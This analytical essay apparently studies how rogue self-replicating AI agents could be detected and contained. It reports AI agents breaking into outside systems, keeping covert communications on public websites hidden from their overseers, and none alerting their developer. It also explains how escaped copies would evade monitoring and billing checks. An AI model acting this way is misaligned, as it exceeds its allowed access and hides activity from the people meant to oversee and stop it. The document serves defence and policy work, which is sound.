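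OpenAI still hadn't connected its agents with the attack. An attack on OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm on July 19. In that attack, agents read 956 stored secrets. Some of these were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. With an escaped agent, there might be no company holding the other half of the evidence. (Attribution is hard enough that RAND, which published Baran's memorandum, has run an exercise on attributing an attack.)

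The number of agents involved didn't give them away either. If 1,200 people were plotting something, one of them would probably talk. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, but the claim concerns one case that OpenAI already understood. The monitoring also covers only models whose reasoning OpenAI can read.

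### Anthropic's searches and the false police tip

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April, at least 12 weeks before the search began. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

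In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. The system could do this without detecting that an AI model had written the package. Defenders can sometimes stop the immediate harm long before anyone works out what caused it, but the agent that caused it can then try something else.

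The first search also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It was in a set of test runs with internet access that the search had overlooked, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

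A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew about these four. But even that search would be unlikely to miss many others, since its chance of missing four more would also be about 6%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain a large number of similar break-ins, though it can't rule out one or two.

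A less serious case took about two months to come to light. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Spam filtering probably limits the harm from many such messages, but it also makes people less likely to ask who sent them.

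### The German wiki and the sites found later

OpenAI's agents first managed to edit the German programmers' wiki on May 24, according to tbreak. By June 19 the site's moderator was deleting their pages, and the agents responded by making backup pages. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that outside researchers discovered the activity in late August while looking for unauthorized AI agents online.

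OpenAI probably knew about the agents before the public did. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers think that employees found the agents and shut them down. Some of the delay before the public heard was therefore a delay in disclosure, which matters because other defenders can't look for an agent they haven't heard of. European law requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful AI models within 15 days, and the worst within two. No American law required OpenAI to disclose this incident.

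The search went much faster once people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an AI agent, told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, and was sharing new sites within hours. A volunteer group has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

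Other investigators got different totals. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reports one count of 18 previously unknown sites and another of 23. Sydney Von Arx, whose group made the higher count, said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Many of the finds consist of only a few posts, and volunteers often can't tell which company's agents wrote them. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new finds also showed activity both earlier and later than previously known.

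### How long it took

| Case | Start | First sign that something was wrong | When someone identified the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face detected it within days | July 20 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | PyPI removed one malicious package within about an hour | July 24 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | None reported | August |
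| German wiki | May 24 | The moderator was deleting pages by June 19 | Late August, though OpenAI probably knew earlier |
| False police tip | July | The tip ended up marked as spam | About two months later |

These delays probably understate the problem, because the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's announcement. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from public reports, warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

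### Why an escaped copy would be a different problem

All the agents in these cases were running for the companies that developed them, and nobody has reported that any of them copied its model to an outside machine. The developers had records of the agents' actions and, in many cases, their written reasoning. They could also stop the agents once they understood what was happening. People trying to find a copy on a stranger's server would have none of these advantages.

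But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were harder to notice than an escaped copy might be. Most of the break-ins happened during hacking tests, where an attack looks like normal work. The agents were also supposed to be using the companies' processors, so nobody would have asked why a large AI model was running there.

The incidents are therefore good evidence that companies can overlook rogue agents for weeks or months even with excellent records. They don't show how long an escaped copy would go unnoticed. It could be much longer, or shorter if the copy landed somewhere conspicuous.

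### The signals a copy would give off

An agent that carries a large model has to move a very large file, keep powerful processors busy and get somebody to pay for them. The eight H100s it might need would cost about $11,500 a month at $2 an hour each. If the agent charges this to a stolen account, the account's owner will probably question the charge, though perhaps not until the end of the month.

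None of these signals is reliable everywhere. Someone has to be monitoring the network to notice the transfers, even though several experts have emphasized how conspicuous they would be. Heavy processor use is suspicious on a machine that should be idle, but it is normal on one that a customer has rented to run AI. A bill would raise suspicion only if it went to someone who didn't expect it, and an agent that paid from its own earnings would look like an ordinary paying customer.

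A small model produces much weaker signals. One that runs on a single H100 would cost about $1,440 a month, which a medium-sized company might not question. In the household version, each television box would have to download only its share of the model, about as much data as a short video. If running the model used an extra 5 watts, an infected box would use 3.6 more kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost less than a dollar in most places. The owner might notice that the box had become slow but assume that the device itself was at fault.

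A hosting company has little to notice when agents consist of text files and use a hosted model. The model provider can find them much more easily because it receives every request they make to the model.

Even a clear signal may be hard to use when rogue agents are rare. Anthropic's initial scan picked out about 1.9% of the 481 million records, and those 9.2 million records contained four serious incidents. Anthropic could have an AI model read them all, but a cloud company usually couldn't read what its customers' models were doing. If it ran an equally selective scan on a million rented machines, it would pick out about 19,000 of them. It would then need an easy second check, such as asking the customers, but a rogue agent might answer as the customer.

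Spreading makes detection easier, since every new copy is another chance for somebody to notice. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being noticed each day, independently of the others. A single copy would go unnoticed for 100 days on average, but with 100 copies, the chance that somebody notices at least one on a given day is about 63%. With 1,000 copies, it is nearly certain. A fast-growing population of agents would therefore probably not stay secret for long, even if each copy were hard to detect. For the same reason, defenders would be less likely to notice the remaining copies near the end of a cleanup, when only a few are left.

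### Why finding some copies doesn't show that none are left

OpenAI's cleanup shows that a company can miss a model even when searching its own systems. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind the attack. Six days later, on July 29, they found another version, which had been receiving little traffic and wasn't trying to spread.

A search has to find what agents leave behind as well as copies of the agents. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator control of the software system. Deleting every copy of the earlier agents would not have prevented that.

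Two groups can estimate how much they have missed by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the groups that counted 18 and 23 of the new websites had 12 in common, a number invented for this example. The second group would have found two thirds of the first group's sites. If it had also found two thirds of all the sites, there would be about 35 in total. The two groups would have found 29 between them and missed about six.

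This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. The assumption is clearly wrong here, because many investigators searched for the same names and phrases. Sites with those traces would tend to be on both lists and sites without them on neither, so more than six sites are probably missing. The same problem would affect a search for copies of an agent, particularly if the copies had changed since they separated. Two antivirus companies that search for the same file will get similar results, but both may miss copies in which that file has changed.

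Sinkholes help defenders count the devices in a botnet, but they would be little use against a self-contained agent that contacted nobody. Searching the network also would not find copies on machines that were switched off.

Defenders could instead wait to see whether the agent reappears. Suppose they think there is an even chance that some copy survived, and that a surviving population would reveal itself in any given month with a probability of 20%. If *t* months pass without any sign of it, the probability that a copy is still out there falls to

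0.8<sup>*t*</sup> / (0.8<sup>*t*</sup> + 1).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy of the agent survived a cleanup, and that a surviving copy would reveal itself in 20% of months. After six months with no sign of one, the probability that a copy survives is about 21%, and after a year it is about 6%. These results depend heavily on the 20% figure. If a surviving copy would reveal itself in only 2% of months, the probability after a year is still 44%. If it is dormant and gives no signs at all, waiting provides no information. Nobody knows the right figure for an AI agent, so an announcement that one had been eradicated would rest partly on a guess.

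Searching can still make defenders confident that few copies remain on the machines they have checked. That may be enough for containment, but it will rarely justify switching off monitoring.

### A blind detection exercise

Real incidents can't show what share of copies people find, because nobody has a complete list. An exercise could supply one. The organizers would place harmless programs by hand on the machines of companies and households that had agreed to take part, and keep a sealed record of where they were. The programs would only imitate the file transfers, processor use and bills of a replicating agent, without copying themselves.

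The people who monitor those machines would know that an exercise might happen sometime that year, but not when, where or how many programs to expect. Some networks would receive none, since otherwise a team could do well by reporting everything suspicious. The organizers would measure:

- how long it took for anyone to notice the first program, and whether it was the machine's owner, a hosting company or an internet provider;
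- how much longer it took to recognize that it represented an AI agent and connect it with the others;
- what share of the programs people found, with separate results for large models, small models and text-file agents;
- how many innocent programs they reported for each real find;
- how many programs were still running when the searchers declared that they had finished.

The last number is the most important for eradication, and no published incident provides it. The organizers could also use it to judge how far to trust the estimates from overlapping lists, by comparing those estimates with the sealed record.

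The exercise would have to be fairly large. If searchers found all ten of ten programs, their true success rate could easily be as low as 75%. To show with 95% confidence that they find at least 95% of such programs, they would need to find about 60 out of 60. That is feasible on rented servers but would be harder on household devices, because the organizers would need thousands of volunteers who agreed to take part and then mostly forgot about it, so that they paid as little attention as the owners of infected television boxes would.

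## How fast defenders would have to act, and the last resorts

Once defenders have found a spreading agent, they can reduce its numbers only by removing copies faster than it makes new ones. The speed they need depends on the doubling time, which is how long the population takes to double when nobody interferes.

If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.26, each day. To cancel that growth, defenders have to remove 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%, of the copies every day. The three-day doubling time is an assumption, since Zhou and Freeman say only that an agent on household devices might double in "days."

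| Doubling time | Share of copies to remove just to stop growth | Growth if defenders spend a week getting ready |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 9% a day | 2 times |
| Three days | 21% a day | 5 times |
| One day | 50% a day | 128 times |
| 53 minutes | 55% an hour | More copies than there are computers |

The last row comes from a simulator that Palisade built using its measured replication times and success rates. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in this simulation, doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as poorly defended as those in Palisade's tests. The simulation also overestimates the speed because the Opus agents installed a weaker model, so a real chain would slow down after the first step.

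Isolating a copy counts as removing it in this arithmetic, as long as the copy can no longer spread.

The percentages also don't show how many machines defenders would have to clean. Suppose a response team can clean 500 a day. If the agent doubles every three days, the team can hold the population at about 1,900 copies, because that many copies produce 500 new ones a day. Unchecked, a single copy would grow to that number in 33 days, and from then on the team would fall further behind every day. A team ten times as large could hold the population at about 19,000, but the agent would reach that number only ten days later. Hiring more people therefore gives defenders very little extra time. They need methods that can stop more copies as the outbreak grows, such as an update that a manufacturer sends to every device it made, or a model provider's refusal to serve any of the copies.

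Past cleanups have mostly been far slower than 21% a day. Conficker infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, which is about 0.13% a day. Quarantine was much faster in the European Mirai trial described earlier, where 92% of quarantined customers were clean after two weeks, or about 17% a day at a steady rate. An agent saved in storage would be harder to remove than Mirai, but quarantine would at least limit the harm it could do before it was removed.

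Doing this everywhere is an old idea. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that internet providers isolate infected computers, then clean and update them before letting them reconnect. This would work fairly well against an agent running on home computers, if providers could tell which customers had one.

### What it would have taken to stop Code-Red

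On July 19, 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours by trying internet addresses at random. In the 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used the outbreak to work out how quickly networks would have to respond to such a worm and how many would have to take part.

They borrowed a standard model of infectious disease. If *i* is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, then

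*di*/*dt* = *βi*(1 − *i*),

where *β* is the rate at which each infected computer infects others while nearly all of them are still healthy. The outbreak grows exponentially at first and slows down as the worm runs out of targets.

For Code-Red, *β* is easy to estimate. Of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, 360,000 belonged to vulnerable computers, so about one attempt in 12,000 succeeded. The simulated worm made ten attempts a second, so each infected computer found a new victim about every 20 minutes.

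The researchers compared two defenses:

- *Address blacklisting* blocks all traffic from computers that defenders know are infected. Defenders have to identify every infected computer separately.
- *Content filtering* blocks any traffic that matches a description of the worm. One description stops every copy.

Blacklisting contained the worm only if defenders blocked each infected computer within 20 minutes, which was less time than the computer took, on average, to infect another. If they took two hours, the worm reached every vulnerable computer within a day. Content filtering kept the worm to 1% of the vulnerable computers even if defenders took up to two hours to respond.

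Moore and colleagues counted a defense as successful only if it worked in 95% of the simulated outbreaks, because a worm that happens to find several victims early spreads much faster than average. Without any defense, the simulated worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable computers within four hours, but as many as 80% in the unluckier runs.

For the 20 minutes and two hours, the researchers optimistically assumed that every network takes part and that all of them learn about an infection at the same moment. When they dropped that assumption, the location of the filters mattered more than their number. With a two-hour response, filters around the customers of 75% of all networks still let the worm infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the share of infected computers below 5%, because those providers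 also carry other networks' traffic.

A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red would have infected at least 18% of the vulnerable computers however quickly the 100 best-connected providers reacted, because a small share of the routes between computers bypassed all 100 providers. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenders would need automatic systems that acted within minutes on nearly every route across the internet, and called building them a daunting task.

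### A slower agent that adapts

An agent that doubled every three days would be much easier to contain if it otherwise behaved like Code-Red. In the simulation, Code-Red initially doubled about every 14 minutes, roughly 310 times as fast. Stretching the deadlines by the same factor gives defenders 4.3 days to isolate each copy, or 26 days to put a common filter in place. (The 4.3 days is another way of expressing the 21%. If defenders remove 21% of the copies each day, a copy lasts 4.3 days on average.)

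Gaps in coverage would also matter less against a slow agent. On the researchers' map of the internet in 2001, the 100 best-connected networks carried 98.9% of the routes between vulnerable computers. If filters on those networks stopped 98.9% of the agent's attempts to spread, its doubling time would rise from three days to about nine months. The map is 25 years old, so the exact percentage no longer applies.

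Much of this advantage disappears if the agent adapts, because a filter needs something that stays the same from copy to copy. Moore and colleagues note in a footnote that a worm that kept changing its form might need a separate description for every infected computer. Filtering would then work no better than blacklisting, and the defenders' deadline would fall from 26 days to 4.3 days. In 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the other cases took months. An agent can therefore spread faster than defenders respond, even if it is hundreds of times slower than a worm from 2001.

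An adaptive agent could also find new flaws to exploit, which would give it more targets. Code-Red used one flaw, and most of the affected servers were patched within 16 days. An agent that doubled every three days would grow about 40-fold in that time. If it found a second flaw that doubled the number of machines it could enter, each random attempt would be twice as likely to succeed. Its doubling time would fall to a day and a half, and defenders would have to remove 37% of copies a day to stop its growth, instead of 21%. This applies only if the agent's growth is limited by how fast it finds victims. On slow television boxes, running the agent's own model would take most of the time, and extra targets wouldn't make the model run faster.

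### Who is allowed to remove it

Owners can unplug or erase their own machines, but almost everyone else needs permission. In the United States and many other countries, it is a crime to access someone's computer without authorization, even to delete malware. A security company that finds 10,000 infected devices can therefore warn the owners and their internet providers, but usually can't clean the devices itself.

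Cloud companies and internet providers can cut off their own customers, but that does little about a copy already running on somebody else's hardware that doesn't need a connection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. That division of work seems sensible for data centers but much less useful for a television box that nobody can secure.

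Courts can fill some of the gap. Since December 2016, a single US federal judge has been able to let investigators remotely enter damaged computers in many parts of the country at once. Before that, investigators could have needed a separate warrant for each court district. In April 2021, the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners hadn't removed them. But it did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware, so an agent that was still spreading could have re-entered the same servers.

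The rule also concerns investigations of computer crimes that require some kind of intent. If nobody had meant the agent to spread, prosecutors would probably have to persuade the judge that there was a crime to investigate. Lawmakers could fix this in advance so that prosecutors wouldn't have to argue the question during an outbreak.

An American warrant doesn't authorize the FBI to clean computers abroad, and the response to the PlugX malware shows how slowly countries can act together. One version of PlugX spreads on USB drives, and its operators had abandoned the server address that it contacted for instructions. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over that address. Over the next six months, about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, but sending it to other people's computers raised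 legal problems, so Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities. The FBI got its first warrant in August 2024, 11 months after the takeover, and had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers by January 2025.

PlugX wasn't an emergency, and governments would surely move faster against an AI agent that was doing visible damage. But they would have fewer ways to remove it, because unlike PlugX, such an agent might have no delete command and no single address that every copy contacted. They would also need to cooperate quickly, since Palisade's agent crossed three borders in under three hours. The main international treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, gives its members round-the-clock contacts who can ask each other to preserve evidence. It doesn't oblige a country to remove software from its citizens' machines when another country asks, and neither Russia nor China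 has joined.

### Thirty-five seconds on OpenAI's own machines

None of these delays applies when one company owns the machines, runs the model and can stop both. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks jobs using AI models across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. When monitoring software finds that a job should stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This refusal can be delayed because the check relies partly on recently stored answers, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

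If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the model refuses every request that depends on it until it works again. OpenAI's research jobs stop unless they keep receiving permission. If the design works as intended, an agent that attacked its own off switch would shut itself down. Kubernetes, by contrast, keeps replacing copies until someone changes the instruction.

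The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring software triggers a stop. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alarm, and far more time was lost before anyone stopped it. Control Room may shorten this delay too, because the monitoring software can pause a dangerous job without waiting for a person. But the software must first recognize the danger, which was the hard part in June.

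Control Room is also only one layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes others, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring when staff use a model. According to 凤凰网, the company has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from its public services.

Control Room makes it much less likely that an agent could spend days working on an escape from OpenAI's computers. It would not stop an agent that criminals have built from an open-weight model, or a copy that had moved its weights to a stranger's server, since that copy would never send requests to Control Room for approval.

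### What a national shutdown cuts

Governments have cut entire countries off from the internet, usually to suppress protests. Just after midnight on January 28, 2011, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew their routes from the global network on government orders, within about half an hour. One smaller provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Some Egyptians used ordinary telephone lines to dial into internet providers abroad. Service returned after five days, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more.

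In November 2019, Iran took about a day to shut down its internet, cutting connectivity to around 5% of its usual level. Many domestic services, including banking, kept working because Iran had built a national network that could run without the global internet. In September 2025, the Taliban cut Afghanistan's fiber-optic connections for about two days. Mobile phone service also failed because it relied on the same fiber, and airlines canceled flights.

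A state can therefore isolate its territory quickly if a few companies that answer to the government control its connections abroad. This would be harder in the United States, which has many more operators and connections. No government can isolate another country's networks by giving orders to its own companies. Even a complete cut leaves the machines running. A copy of an agent in an Egyptian data center could have kept running in 2011, and a copy in Iran in 2019 could have kept looking for targets on the domestic network.

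An internet shutdown would stop a text-file agent that used a model hosted abroad, but the model's provider could also stop it by closing an account, without disrupting air travel. A shutdown might temporarily keep an agent that carried its own weights out of one country, or trap it there. Responders could use that time to clean machines, but they would have to distribute fixes and coordinate their work without the internet.

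### Nuclear pulses

RAND, which in 1964 published Baran's ideas for a network that could survive a nuclear attack, has since assessed last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers whether the United States could use electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown or special-purpose AI. Vermeer chose these three options because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to use them at short notice without anyone else's agreement.

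According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer took up the subject because people kept suggesting "wild options" without asking whether they would work. The AI he considers is much more dangerous than any known system. It threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, has access to important physical and computer systems, and can keep running without human maintenance. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, though he thinks they would often be better when defenders know where the AI is.

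A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per meter. That would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, which could destroy small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and the walls of large data centers may offer good protection. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off such a weapon.

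Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would strongly affect an area of only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would have to be spread out over time, because the atmosphere needs an unknown period to recover after each one.

Vermeer sets out four conditions for the plan to make sense. The pulses would have to damage enough of the right equipment. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and a way to deliver them. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though the operation would look exactly like a first strike. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four could hold for a worldwide attack.

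The third condition may be the hardest to meet. The pulses might well damage the electrical grid, which would disrupt an AI that depended on it. But a data center with thick walls and its own generators could keep running after hospitals and water systems had lost power. If the AI also had backups, as ordinary companies do, it might recover before people did.

### Shutting down the global internet

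The aim of a shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three methods, which defenders could combine.

The first option is to stop routing traffic. The internet's separate networks continually announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew those announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Other networks' monitoring systems might also classify the change as a fault and automatically try to undo it. A very capable AI might set up new routes through networks it controlled.

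The second is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this the more practical approach because all 12 are in the United States or allied countries. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most look-ups would probably fail only after about a day. The AI could also avoid look-ups by using numerical addresses directly.

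The third is to disconnect the physical links. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the internet traffic between continents, and a small number of exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to each other, handle a disproportionate share of all traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and large companies' private links. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of them would be physically impossible in any useful amount of time.

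Defenders can therefore slow the network down by hitting its busiest points, but they can't be sure of separating every copy from every other.

Even within the United States, the legal authority for a shutdown is uncertain. A 1934 law lets the president take control of or close wire communications facilities during a war or a threat of war, but nobody has tested in court whether that would cover shutting down the internet because of a rogue AI.

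All three methods would also cause enormous harm, because payments, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry depend on the internet. At best they would contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove its copies.

Vermeer mainly doubts whether losing systems that exist mostly for human convenience would stop a clever AI. That doubt applies less to the agents that exist now. An agent that downloads its weights from a public website and looks up its targets by name might be helpless within a day or two of a shutdown. Shutting down the world's internet is most likely to work against agents like this, but they wouldn't justify it.

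### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that would spread through the same machines as the rogue AI. In one version, which he calls digital vermin, self-copying programs would use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the other, a hunter/killer AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Clark has suggested something similar, comparing defensive agents on the internet to white blood cells.

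Digital vermin would have to break into machines, adapt to each one, and compete with a rogue AI that might be trying to delete them. Ideally they would have an off switch for after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the AI might find the switch and use it. Without one, people could defeat the AI and still be left with the vermin, which they had designed to be hard to remove.

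A hunter/killer AI would need to be good at hacking, able to defeat an adaptive opponent, and under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because an AI that has to respect strict limits may lose to one that doesn't. But the hunter would have much more computing power, since it could legally use whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. That advantage would be overwhelming against an agent running on household devices.

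An early example of this kind of software is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It generated so much traffic while searching for computers that it disrupted many of the networks it was meant to protect, including the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Welchia was crude, and a modern AI could be far more careful. But Welchia's protective purpose didn't prevent the harm, and its author, like Blaster's, had no right to enter those computers.

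Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. He suggests that governments might send out the hunters first, then shut down the internet to stop any surviving copies from spreading, and save nuclear pulses for last. Governments would need to plan this order carefully, because a shutdown could also cut the hunters off from the people meant to control them and from the data centers that gave them their advantage.

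Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan with other countries before a crisis. This follows fairly well for the AI he describes, but it depends on his considering only measures that one country could take alone, quickly and globally, which excluded the cooperation that ended most botnets. Many local actions might stop a less capable agent, even if each would be useless against a superhuman one. Vermeer says that planning in advance could make such local and national responses possible.

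### Deciding who is responsible

Before using any of these measures, a government would have to decide what it was fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different groups. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. About a third of the participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

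The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

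The participants' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

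The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in shutting down networks. A wrong guess would therefore waste time and could make an enemy of a country whose cooperation was essential. Participants in all four groups wanted a private channel, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI with the Chinese government.

Waiting for certainty would also be harmful. An agent that doubled every three days would have grown fivefold in the week between the two halves of the exercise. The participants wanted the government to become much better at tracing AI attacks, but they recognized that private companies have much of the expertise needed.

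Many participants thought that responding effectively to the agents in the second half of the exercise might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about whether a real agent could be contained, because the organizers had written the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario. The disagreement over attribution is better evidence, since it arose in every group and the scenario didn't dictate how anyone should respond. However, the players were only role-playing, and real officials would have intelligence that they lacked.

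Smith and colleagues also report measures that the participants considered worthwhile no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could begin these measures without waiting a week to find out who was responsible. But officials would have to know which data centers to isolate, and the participants expected to depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks to tell them.
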